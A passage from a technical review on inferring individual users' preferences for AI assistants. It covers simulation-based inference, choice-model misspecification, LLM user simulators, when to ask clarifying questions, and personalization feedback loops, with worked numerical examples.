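### Learning the mismatch from real data

O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, try to correct the model itself. After training a network to imitate the simulator, they add random noise to its output and learn how large the noise must be in each direction for the result to resemble real observations. They fit this error model and the inference network together by maximizing a tighter version of the evidence lower bound. Finally, they train the inference network further on simulations with the learned noise added.

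They tested the method on simulators of cancer cells, an epidemic, a pendulum and the light of stars, each of which differed from the test data in a known way. In the epidemic test data, for example, health offices recorded some weekend infections on Monday. Each method had 100,000 simulations, and those that learn from real data also had 10,000 observations without their true parameters. The table's coverage measure is zero for a calibrated network, negative for an overconfident one and positive for one that is too cautious.

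| Task | Ordinary network | Preset noise in training | Self-consistency | Learned error model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer cells | −0.44 | 0.00 | −0.45 | 0.00 |
| Epidemic | −0.45 | 0.09 | −0.45 | 0.05 |
| Pendulum | −0.45 | −0.21 | −0.41 | 0.19 |
| Star light | −0.29 | −0.49 | −0.49 | 0.01 |

The learned error model was close to calibrated on three tasks and too cautious on the pendulum. Preset noise, which is related to Wu and colleagues' method, worked only when it resembled the actual mismatch. Self-consistency did badly, but it is designed only to recover the posterior of the assumed model, and the test measured whether intervals contained the true parameters. It also had to use an estimated likelihood here.

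Learning the error takes several stages of training. It also takes enough observations, because coverage was poor with very few and stable above about 100. A service with millions of users would have plenty. When the simulator is correct, the method slightly overestimates uncertainty because the learned noise never quite shrinks to zero.

The developer must still choose the form of the error. O'Callaghan and colleagues used Gaussian noise, which suits continuous measurements but not choices between two answers. A slip rate shared by all users would be a natural substitute, but real data could distinguish it from mild tastes only if the comparisons offered different contrasts. O'Callaghan and colleagues acknowledge that any method without known true parameters depends on its assumptions about the mismatch.

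A correction can also worsen predictions where the simulator was already accurate. *Scalable Diffusion SBI for Compositional Inference under Simulator Misspecification* tests a simulator that is wrong only for a limited range of measurements. More aggressive retraining moved the posterior closer to the truth but made the learned likelihood worse outside that range. If people make mistakes mainly when both answers are long, a correction fitted to those comparisons could worsen predictions for short answers.

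Side information could help limit a correction to the cases that need it. *MA-SBI* (2026) adjusts each observation before it enters a trained network, and chooses the adjustment from side information such as a text embedding. An assistant would have the text of both answers to use in this way. But a rival method that learns from cases with known true parameters did better on an epidemic with weekend reporting delays. For preferences, such cases would have to come from something like a paid panel.

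### Slow inference for unusual users

If the likelihood is a formula, a developer can use the network for most people and a slower method for the rest. Li, Vehtari and colleagues combine the two in a three-step workflow. The workflow keeps the network's posterior for people who pass the distance test. For the others, it first tries importance sampling, which weights each of the network's draws by prior times likelihood, divided by the probability the network gave that draw. This is the ratio from the self-consistency table. In 2,000 draws, the overconfident network in that table would produce about 1,960 with a taste of 2 and 20 with each other taste. After weighting, the shares are 56%, 43% and 1%, as in the true posterior.

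This works only if the network produces some draws near the plausible values. In the example, 20 draws carry 43% of the total weight, so a few more or fewer of them would change the answer noticeably. The program checks how unevenly the largest weights are distributed. If a few draws carry too much of the weight, it switches to MCMC and starts the random walks from the network's draws, which usually makes the walks shorter.

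Li, Vehtari and colleagues tried the workflow on 15,000 people from the online test that supplied the study of 1.2 million.

| Step | People entering | People with an accepted posterior | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and distance test | 15,000 | 13,498 | 1 minute, after 85 minutes of training |
| Importance sampling | 1,502 | 827 | 47 minutes |
| MCMC | 675 | 554 | 526 minutes |

The test flagged 10% of people, twice the share it would flag if everyone behaved as simulated. The whole process took 11 hours, compared with an estimated 193 hours to run MCMC on everyone. MCMC accounted for about 80% of the computing time, although fewer than 5% of people reached that step. For 121 people, no step produced an acceptable posterior in the time allowed.

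The workflow is less useful when a population varies more than the prior assumes. In another test, on a statistical model of extreme values, the researchers drew the true parameters from a prior twice as wide as the training prior. The distance test flagged 477 of 1,000 datasets, and 33 remained unresolved at the end.

The fallback is practical for an assistant with 10 million users. If 2% of users needed slow inference, at one minute each, the total would be about 3,300 hours of computing, which about 140 machines could finish in a day. At the rates in the test on 15,000 people, importance sampling and MCMC would take about 6,400 hours and leave about 81,000 users without an accepted estimate. The system would have to repeat this computation whenever it updated everyone's estimates.

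The workflow corrects only extrapolation error, so it wouldn't fix a model that ignores slips. The user with 14 detailed picks would probably pass the distance test, and with such a model even MCMC would assign indifference a probability of 66%.

### Tests on choices between answers

Wu and colleagues tested training with contamination on response times, and O'Callaghan and colleagues tested learned error models on physics and biology. Mishra and colleagues tested self-consistency on air traffic, neurons and images. The workflow's closest test to preferences used simulated yes-or-no outcomes with ten unknowns. This model has the same logistic form as Bradley–Terry choices between answers with ten measured features. The workflow resolved all 10,000 datasets, each with 100 outcomes, in five minutes, compared with an estimated 11.5 hours for MCMC alone. But the test data came from the same simulator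 as the training data, so the test measured speed and not protection against a simulation gap.

Variational Preference Learning and Bayesian Pairwise Merging tested the effect of noise in preference data only by reversing choices at random. This is a mild test, because random reversals favour no particular answer and partly cancel out over many choices.

Habits are harder to handle. If the detailed answer always appeared on the left, we couldn't tell a taste for detail from a habit of clicking on the left, however many choices we saw. If the answers appeared in random positions, that habit would have the same effect as picking at random, which a simulator with slips can reproduce.

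## How simulated users differ from real ones

No laws of human behaviour are as well tested as the laws used in physics simulators, so a developer has to simulate users with either a choice rule, such as the Bradley–Terry model, or a language model. A choice rule is easy to analyse but leaves out much of how people choose. A language model writes plausible messages, but only a comparison with real users can show whether it behaves as they do.

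### Inattention

The slips in the previous section affected every comparison equally. In practice, some differences between answers are much easier to notice than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this with

log-odds of picking A over B = d + a × (r(A) − r(B))

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of picking A to the chance of picking B. The number a is the attention the comparison gets, and d is a default, such as a habit of picking the longer answer. With a = 1 and d = 0, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

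Suppose answer A is worth 4 more than answer B to a user, but only because B contains a subtle error. If a is 0.1, the user picks A 60% of the time. A user who compares carefully and finds A better by only 0.4 would also pick A 60% of the time. Bradley–Terry treats both users as nearly indifferent.

Attention only rescales the rewards if it is the same for every pair, but it can reverse their order if it varies. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and B's advantage over C is obvious while A's advantages are hard to see. With 100 votes on each pair, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 88 to 12. When every pair has the same number of votes, a fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their total votes. B has 128 and A has 120, so B ranks first even though A won both of its comparisons.

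More votes would not correct this. Xing proves that if attention and defaults can differ between pairs, any set of rewards can explain any set of votes. Even when attention is known, it takes more choices to tell which answer a user prefers as attention falls. At low attention, halving it roughly quadruples the number needed.

Bradley–Terry also implies that the log-odds around any cycle of comparisons (A against B, B against C, C against A) add up to zero. Xing tested this on 15,001 votes between 32 chatbots on Arena. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the squared log-odds, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. This is evidence against a single reward scale, but the estimated loss from using one was only 0.0013 bits per vote. The votes came from many people and prompts, and pooling them can create cycles even if every voter is attentive. An average over whole chatbots is also weak evidence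 of how often people miss an error in a particular answer.

*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) analyses two choice rules in which people may overlook each attribute of an option independently. It proves that researchers can infer both attention and preferences from people's choices if they control which options and attributes people see. A travel site could show only the prices of two flights, for example, but a chatbot can't show a user the accuracy of an answer without also showing its length and style.

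*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) directs people's attention instead. Its version of Bradley–Terry has a separate attention weight for each feature in each question. Suppose accuracy is worth 3 to a user and good formatting is worth 1, and the user compares a plain, accurate answer with a well-formatted, wrong one. With full attention to both features, the log-odds of picking the accurate answer are 3 − 1 = 2, so the user picks it 88% of the time. If the attention weight on accuracy is only 0.1, the log-odds are 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, and the user picks it 33% of the time. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model would infer from these choices that the user values formatting more than accuracy.

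The application is a robot that learns how to carry objects. It identifies the features that a person neglected in earlier demonstrations, discards what it had inferred about those features, and asks the person to compare movements that differ in them. It also tells the person which features to look at, and the model then sets the attention weights on all others to zero. In simulation, the revised prior alone improved the robot's performance by 13.0% after five questions, compared with the standard method. In a study with 12 participants, the prior and the instructions each helped, and combining them helped more.

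The researchers gave the participants goals and told the robot which feature was neglected, so they didn't test whether it could infer people's own wishes. They also assumed that participants followed the instructions about attention. In simulations with a single neglected feature, the instructions helped at first but later lowered performance, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. An assistant that asked a user to judge only accuracy would face the same problem. It might instead record how long users take to choose, since Xing finds that response times and eye movements can contain information that the choices lack.

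### Context effects and changing tastes

A choice can also depend on which other options are present. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes two classic examples, both of which start with a choice between two options, A and B. In the attraction effect, adding a third option that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, makes more people choose A. In the compromise effect, adding an extreme option makes A or B the middle option, and more people choose it. The logit formula allows neither effect, because a new option lowers the probability of every other option by the same proportion. Comparing answers in pairs avoids most of the problem, but PRISM participants rated several answers at each turn, so the other answers on the screen could have affected their ratings.

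Most choice models also assume that a person's tastes stay the same. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 PRISM participants reread their descriptions of how an AI should behave about 22 months after writing them, and 92% agreed that the descriptions still represented their preferences. Specific choices appear less stable. *DRACULA* (2026) asked users which actions an AI research assistant should take, then asked again five months later. The new choices predicted the old ones with an F1 score of 0.672, hardly better than the 0.664 that GPT-5 achieved from the user's history. *DRACULA* attributes some of the change to shifts in what users wanted and whom they were writing for. A simulator with fixed tastes can reproduce such changes only as random noise.

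People may also agree too readily with a preference presented as their own. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot answers and explain their choices. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. They may still have had preferences, since the page didn't show the two answers side by side and some explanations still fitted the original choice. But the result makes the 92% in *PRISM-X* less reassuring, because those participants also saw a statement labelled as their own.

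### How much a wrong choice model distorts the reward

The damage depends on which choices the simulated user gets wrong. Wu trained reward models on data with some labels reversed. Reversing a random 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. Reversing 30% did much more harm when the reversed pairs were close than when they were clear. With a small language model, the reward model changed its preference on 40% of pairs when the reversed pairs were close, and on 23% when they were the clearest ones. People are also most likely to miss a difference when a pair is close.

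A more general analysis comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's actions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny error in the assumed model of the person can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. For any record of continuous actions, such as joystick movements, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose reward is far from the inferred one. The proof constructs this person by changing the modelled behaviour only at the recorded actions, and real people are unlikely to differ from the model in this way.

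They also prove a reassuring bound:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL(real behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)

This holds if the log probability of each action, as a function of the reward, curves downwards by at least c everywhere (strong log-concavity). With unlimited data, only the assumed model has to meet this condition. The Bradley–Terry model meets it if tastes stay within a limited range.

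We can apply the bound to the user from the previous section who likes detail but picks at random a fifth of the time. A model that doesn't account for the random picks infers a taste of 1.42 when the true taste is 2, a squared error of 0.34. If tastes range from −2 to 2, c is 0.105. The divergence between the real and assumed behaviour is 0.024, so the bound is 0.45. If tastes could range from −4 to 4, c would fall to 0.018 and the bound would rise to 2.7, too loose to be very useful.

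Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also tested simulated players who were short-sighted or misjudged the effects of their actions, and collected demonstrations from 10 people playing a game about landing a spacecraft. The people tended to crash because they didn't allow for gravity. The error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards a model fitted to these people. The reward had only one unknown, the position of the landing pad, so inferring it was far easier than inferring a user's many tastes.

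Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that this analysis leaves the log-concavity condition largely unexamined and assumes that the data fit only one reward function. They also reject squared error as a measure, because multiplying every reward by ten produces a large error even though the ranking of all actions stays the same. The error can also be small when two reward functions rank everything in opposite ways, if the rewards are tiny. Their own measure runs from 0 to 1 and is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all courses of action identically.

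They prove that, by this measure, no continuous model of behaviour is safe against even the smallest errors. For example, a nearly indifferent user with a taste for detail of 0.01 picks the detailed option 50.25% of the time, and one with a taste of −0.01 picks it 49.75% of the time. A tiny change in behaviour thus reverses the inferred taste, which counts as the largest possible error. The mistake would do this user almost no harm, but it could do a great deal if the even split came from inattention to an important difference.

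They also prove that a slightly wrong discount rate, which is how much less people value later rewards, can lead to large errors. Suppose the reward function gives a user 900 when the assistant shows a draft and subtracts 1,000 one turn later. If the user values a reward next turn at 0.9 times the same reward now, the two cancel, and drafts have no effect on the user's behaviour. At 0.89, they add up to a gain of 10, so the user would seek out drafts. A wrong estimate of how randomly people choose doesn't cause such errors, because it only rescales the rewards.

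These theorems allow any reward function, including strange ones like this. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling some out might avoid the problem, and in Bayesian inference a prior could make them improbable. A single choice between two answers involves no discounting, though a long conversation does. The two papers are therefore compatible. Better models of people probably lead to better inferences in ordinary cases, but no theorem guarantees this for an assistant. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a longer paper by Skalse and Abate, reviews experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model led to large errors that shrank as the model improved. It also describes a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that badly wrong solutions are always possible when the reward and the model of behaviour are learned together from one record,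 with a preference for simple explanations.

### Language models in the role of users

A language model can simulate a user without an explicit choice rule. The developer tells it what the user wants, and it writes the user's messages. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people. The simulators and the people played airline or shop customers in 165 tasks, dealing with the same AI agent.

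The researchers scored each simulator on six aspects and averaged the results. For behaviour, they compared how often a feature appears in simulated and human conversations. For example, if 20% of people express uncertainty but 10% of simulated users do, the score is 2 × 10 / (10 + 20), or 67%. The table compares the scores of the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, with the scores from comparing separate groups of people with one another.

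| Aspect | Best simulator | People |
|---|---|---|
| Style of communication | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| How they give information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Asking for clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Rating of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Average | 76.0 | 92.7 |

The simulated users were too cooperative and too similar to one another. They tended to provide all their information at the start, rarely objected to the agent's mistakes, and gave ratings that were too positive. More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically. The human participants were also playing assigned roles, so they may have behaved differently from customers with problems of their own.

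Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real ones in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and gave each user's goal to 24 simulators. A language model described how each user behaved, and a program sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. The researchers then measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across the clusters, using a symmetric measure related to the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

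Two matched samples of real users differed from each other by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulator on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246. On writing, the closest was UserLM-8b at 0.411, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro was next at 0.466. A mixture of simulators with different weaknesses was closer to real users than either simulator alone.

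A simulated user that is realistic in one setting may not be realistic in another. A small model called humanlm-opinion, trained to behave like people, almost matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding. In the customer-service study it scored 46.9, far below most general-purpose models.

Simulated users can also make a system look better than it is. *AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) studied people searching for information through conversation. Real users wrote 12.8 words per message, while a language model playing them wrote 37.5. A classifier given one real and one simulated message picked out the simulated one about 88% of the time. No prompt reduced this below 85%, but fine-tuning the model on real messages lowered it to about chance.

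On turns where real users' queries retrieved little, the prompted simulator's queries raised the retrieval score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.136. Prompting it to write short messages only reduced the difference to 0.087. With the fine-tuned simulator, the difference was 0.014, too small to distinguish from zero. The simulator's judgments of which passages were relevant agreed well with human assessors' judgments, even without a description of the user. A language model may therefore be able to judge what people generally find useful without being able to imitate how a particular person asks for it.

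Simulated users who write too much would also mislead an inference network. Suppose half of users dislike tables, and those who like tables never mention them. Among users who dislike tables, 90% of simulated ones say so in their first message, but only 20% of real ones do. When a first message doesn't mention tables, a network trained on the simulation would infer a 9% chance that the user dislikes them, but the correct figure is 44%.

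### Assistants trained on simulated users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether a simulator's realism affects the assistant trained with it. They trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant against different simulators, all built from the same language model. One simulator followed a prompt to play a user, and another was fine-tuned on what real users wrote in WildChat. Other language models scored every conversation, and each assistant learned to raise its score.

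The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. Over at least five turns, participants picked the better response each time, and the conversation continued from there.

| Assistant | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with fitted simulator | Wins against untrained assistant, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
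| Trained on role-playing | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained on fitted simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The 95% interval for the role-playing result was 46.5% to 54.9%, so the training had no detectable benefit for people. The interval for the fitted simulator was 54.3% to 61.8%. In a direct comparison, the assistant trained on the fitted simulator won 57.3% of the time.

The assistants scored almost the same with the role-playing simulator, at 88.5 and 88.7, but testing them with the fitted simulator revealed the difference between them without any new participants. A second simulator fitted to real behaviour might likewise reveal errors in an inference network that simulation-based calibration misses.

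Better role-playing helped somewhat. On WildBench, a benchmark of real conversations, the assistant trained on the simplest role-playing simulator beat the untrained one 55% of the time. Starting from real opening messages and adding personality descriptions raised this to 61%, still below the 68% for the fitted simulator. A larger fitted simulator raised that figure to 75%, but larger role-playing models brought no significant gain. The fitted simulator's advantage was greatest in creative writing and disappeared in mathematics and coding, where success depends less on learning what the user wants.

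These results are a good reason to fit a simulator to real conversations before using it to train a preference-inference network. But none of these studies estimated a posterior over individual preferences. Suh and colleagues gave their simulator a summary of what the user was trying to achieve in one conversation, not the user's lasting preferences. WildChat doesn't record users' preferences, so it can't supply the pairs of preferences and messages that neural posterior estimation needs. A developer could add preferences to the simulator's prompt, but would then have to check that real people with those preferences write similar messages.

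A simulator can match a population's overall choices perfectly and still be useless for inferring individual preferences. Suppose users pick the detailed answer half the time. Everyone might be indifferent, or half might have a taste for detail of 2 and half a taste of −2. These populations look identical if each user makes only one choice, so telling them apart requires repeated choices by the same users. After one detailed pick, the chance that the same user picks detail again is 50% in the indifferent population and 79% in the divided one.

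A direct test would be to train one inference network on each simulator, give both networks the same real people's reference choices, and compare how well they predict those people's other choices. The 58.1% win rate can't substitute for this test, because the assistant could have improved by learning what most people like without learning how individuals differ.

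## Acting on an uncertain estimate of what a user wants

An inference network gives an assistant probabilities for what a user's tastes might be, but the assistant has to send one reply. The usual rule is to average each reply's reward over the posterior and send the reply with the highest average. Suppose a detailed answer is worth 1, 0 or −1 to users with tastes for detail of 2, 0 or −2, and a brief answer is worth −1, 0 or 1 to the same users. In the four-choice example, the posterior probabilities of these tastes are 0.56, 0.43 and 0.01. The detailed answer has an expected reward of 0.56 − 0.01 = 0.55 and the brief one −0.55, so the assistant should send the detailed one.

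If the assistant can also give a medium-length default answer worth 0.3 to everyone, the detailed answer still has the highest expected reward for this user. For a new user, with a probability of one third for each taste, both tailored answers have an expected reward of 0, so the default is better. The assistant therefore chooses the default when it knows little about a user, without needing a special rule. Some defaults should hold however much it knows. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that one policy for all users may be preferable where truth or safety matters more than individual tastes.

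### Discounting uncertain rewards

A system that searches many replies for the highest score tends to find the ones whose scores are too high. Hahami and colleagues guard against this with a pessimistic reward. They imagine an opponent who can replace the believed distribution of a reply's reward with a worse one, but who pays β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence for moving away from it. The lowest value the opponent can reach, counting that payment, is

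r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

where r is the uncertain reward and E is the average over its distribution. If the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², this becomes a simple variance penalty:

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

When β is very large, the penalty disappears and only the mean counts. As β approaches zero, the first formula approaches the lowest reward the distribution allows.

For the user above, the detailed answer's reward has a mean of 0.55 and a variance of 0.27, while the default's value is known to be 0.3. With β = 1, the detailed answer's penalized value is 0.42, which is still higher than the default's. With β = 0.5, it falls to 0.28, so the default is the better choice.

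The variance penalty is exact only for normal distributions. With β = 0.05, it gives the detailed answer a value of −2.1, although no user could rate it below −1. The first formula gives −0.77. Estimating the variance is also hard. Developers often estimate it from the disagreement among a few reward models, and with five models the typical error is about 71%.

Pessimism is also a choice, since Hahami and colleagues show that a different derivation turns the penalty into a bonus of the same size. If the posterior is right, the penalty only lowers reward. With β = 0.5, this user gets 0.3 per reply instead of an average of 0.55. If the posterior is wrong because it is too narrow, its variance is small, so the penalty has little effect. The method therefore needs calibrated uncertainty, as Hahami and colleagues acknowledge.

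### When a question is worth its cost

The assistant could also ask the user before acting. If we ignore the default and assume that the answer would reveal the user's taste for certain, the assistant could get a reward of 1 from a user with a taste of 2 or −2 and 0 from an indifferent one. For the four-choice user, the expected reward would be 0.56 + 0.01 = 0.57, only 0.02 more than acting now. If the time and annoyance of a question reduce the reward by 0.05, it isn't worth asking. The same question is well worth asking the new user, for whom the expected reward would rise from 0 to 0.67.

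In this example, the value of knowing the user's taste is always twice the probability of the less likely of the two opposed tastes. The assistant's overall uncertainty matters much less. Measured in bits, the four-choice user's posterior has two thirds as much uncertainty as the new user's, but resolving it is worth only 3% as much. Nearly all of the four-choice user's uncertainty is about whether they like detail or don't care, and a detailed answer is fine in both cases.

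A falsely confident posterior stops the assistant from asking when a question would help most. Suppose the network assigns a new user's three possible tastes probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 when each should be one third. The assistant calculates that knowing the taste would add only 0.02, so it sends a detailed answer without asking. Knowing the taste would actually add 0.67, so after subtracting the 0.05 penalty for asking, the assistant loses 0.62. If the two sets of probabilities were reversed, the assistant would ask an unnecessary question and lose only 0.03. By not asking, the assistant also misses the answer that would have corrected its estimate. One remedy is to ask whenever the network flags a user's record as unfamiliar, regardless of the posterior.

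Real answers are noisier than this. If the new user makes only one Bradley–Terry comparison, the expected reward rises to 0.51. A second comparison adds nothing by itself, because it can at most contradict the first and leave the two answers tied. But a second comparison, followed by a third if the first two disagree, would add 0.11 to the expected reward, more than the average of 0.07 deducted for asking. An assistant that looks only one question ahead would miss this gain.

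### Assistants that calculate the value of a question

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that uses a language model to make this calculation. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, it predicts the possible answers and updates the probabilities for each one. The program calculates how much better the best action would be on average after hearing the answer, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the user the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is above zero.

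The researchers tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, recommending flights and shopping from vague requests. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, so the assistant kept asking about diseases after a rule based only on confidence would have stopped. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives separately for each task and cost.

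The method did worse when the penalty for each question was higher. On the mixed animal and disease task, Gemini scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, below the 0 it would have scored by asking nothing. With correct probabilities, the method should on average never do worse than asking nothing, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would reveal. Dong and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were less well calibrated for diseases than for animals.

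An assistant that counts only the current task undervalues questions whose answers it can reuse. For the four-choice user, knowing the taste adds 0.02 per reply, so if asking a question loses 0.05, the gain exceeds the loss after three replies. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, built a benchmark of simulated users with hidden profiles and a series of tasks such as booking flights and hotels. Over 20 tasks, 34% of the unknown preferences worth asking about were worth it only because the answers could be reused. Under a rule that considered only the current task, the assistant asked about 5% of these preferences. Under a rule that added up the expected gains over future tasks, it asked about 80%. Asking about everything was worse than asking nothing. The gains from reuse would be smaller for people whose tastes change.

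Language models rarely behave this way unprompted. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, showed people dialogues in which it had become unclear whether a remembered preference still held. Only 8.5% of the replies people chose just acted on the preference. In most of the others, the assistant asked, checked or offered options. But acting on the preference was the main strategy in 59% of replies by eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7. The models picked a suitable reply from a list 82% of the time but wrote one only 37% of the time. None of five prompting methods consistently fixed this, although training the models on people's choices helped.

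### Learning which question to ask

Scoring every question separately keeps the user waiting. *PABBO* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) amortizes the choice of question itself. In use, its network takes the user's earlier comparisons and scores each pair of options it could show next, without computing a posterior over the user's tastes.

The training data are artificial reward functions, each standing for one user. In each round, the network picks a pair of options, the program reports which has the higher reward, and the network receives the highest reward among all the options shown so far. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network to increase its total reward over all rounds, so it can learn to ask a question that helps only after a later one has been asked. The network is also trained to predict the results of comparisons, because the reward alone gives too little guidance early in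 training.

PABBO chose pairs about 12 times faster than the fastest standard method, and on three test functions absent from training it came closest to the best option. It ranked second on a candy dataset and third on a sushi dataset, with results that varied widely between runs. The sushi scores were averages over many people and the candy ranking combined many people's votes, so neither test shows that PABBO can find one person's favourite. It also works with a fixed number of questions and doesn't decide whether a question is worth asking. Zhang and colleagues say that it may fail on users whose preferences are unlike the functions it was trained on, and that it needs a separate network for each number of features.

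*VISTA* uses the posterior to choose questions and to decide when to stop. After each survey answer, the inference network updates the posterior, a bell curve over possible users, in one pass. The program then draws 64 possible users from the curve and picks the question whose answer would reveal most about how the person will answer the target questions. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal less than a set fraction of what was expected from the first. On American and British answers to the World Values Survey, it stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and kept 94% of the accuracy gained from a full set of answers. Standard adaptive testing kept at most 42%. This is evidence from real people that an amortized posterior can guide questions well, though survey items are much more uniform than requests to an assistant.

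A question can reveal a lot about a person without helping them much, as the four-choice example showed. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) chooses questions that reduce uncertainty about how a user would rank investment portfolios, then recommends the portfolio with the highest expected utility. With simulated investors, this gave better recommendations than earlier methods in the first few turns. But a system that chooses questions this way can ask some that only help rank portfolios the user would never buy.

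### The case for personalizing

Tailoring replies to each user helps only if users differ in ways that matter to them. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues argue in *Personalisation within bounds* (preprint 2023, published 2024) that people can legitimately disagree about how a chatbot should speak and what values should guide it, and that learning from each user could serve them better. In their three-tier proposal, national or international rules set the outer limits, an organization's own rules narrow them, and users get what they prefer within both.

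*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an ordinary example of the need for personalization, in which an expert and a beginner ask about the same concept. Refusing to personalize can also harm users. The admissions chatbot that learned to mention Pell Grants less would have done less harm if it had been able to identify which students needed them.

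Evidence that personalization helps is mixed. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) treats each user's preferences as a mixture of named attributes and adjusts a chatbot's output as the text is generated. With 50 to 100 examples per user, the method significantly outperformed standard shared training on PRISM, a dataset from real people. But *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) cites other work in which methods without personalization often did as well or better. Variational Reward Factorization falls between these results, with modest gains on PRISM.

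### One error across a whole group

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models on users with common and rare preferences. Variational Preference Learning (VPL), the earliest of the amortized reward models, and a single model for everyone both did much worse for users with rare preferences.

| Reward model | PersonalLLM, majority | PersonalLLM, minority | DSP, majority | DSP, minority |
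|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 88% | 57% | 79% | 31% |
| VPL | 87% | 50% | 77% | 31% |
| PAFO | 91% | 75% | 79% | 74% |

An accuracy of 31% is worse than chance and means that the model usually predicted the majority's choice for people who wanted the opposite. PAFO trains a specialist model for each group, then trains a single model to imitate all of them. It requires each user's group label during training but not afterwards. Ordinary training with more weight on minority users reached 73% accuracy for them on both datasets, so much of their low accuracy came from unbalanced data.

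The shared model's results show that amortization isn't the root cause of this harm. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) likewise found that reward models were poorly aligned with several demographic groups, and that prompting them to take a group's side was not enough to correct the misalignment. Amortization adds the inference network's own errors. If the network maps a certain kind of record to the wrong estimate, every user with such a record gets that estimate at once. A separate, converged MCMC run for each user would avoid this part of the error. However, retraining the network once can correct it for all of them.

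### Answers that shape the next data

An assistant that tailors its answers also changes what it can learn next. If an initially indifferent user's taste for detail rises by 0.05 with every detailed answer and falls by 0.05 with every brief one, 40 detailed answers would bring it to 2, and the user would pick detail 88% of the time. Had the 40 answers been brief, it would be −2. In both cases, under a model that assumes fixed tastes, the assistant would appear to have been right from the start, and the model would pass a calibration test on the user's latest choices.

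Real tastes also change, though probably less smoothly. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that receiving support from an AI shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen to receive it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes more generally that a repeated selection may reflect an existing preference, earlier exposure or both, and that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's last reply.

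Missing data can sustain an error even if tastes stay fixed. In a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a platform collected data on an item only if it had recommended that item. Its data soon represented one group of users well but took much longer to represent the other. Adding some randomness to what a system selects can help. *PREFER* (2026) tested a system that summarizes product reviews for a simulated user whose interests shifted. The version that chose its material partly at random followed the shift better than the version without randomness.

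Random variation lowers the average value of replies, though. Sending the four-choice user a brief answer one time in twenty would lose an average of 0.055 per reply, which is more than the loss from the single question that wasn't worth asking.

These loops can arise with any personalization. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) argues that personalizing a model replaces one echo chamber for everyone with a small one for each user. Amortized systems that learn from real users also have a shared loop, because retraining on tailored conversations changes the network and the prior even for people who weren't in those conversations. A network trained only on simulated people avoids the shared loop but can't track changes in the real population.

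### What people choose and what they endorse

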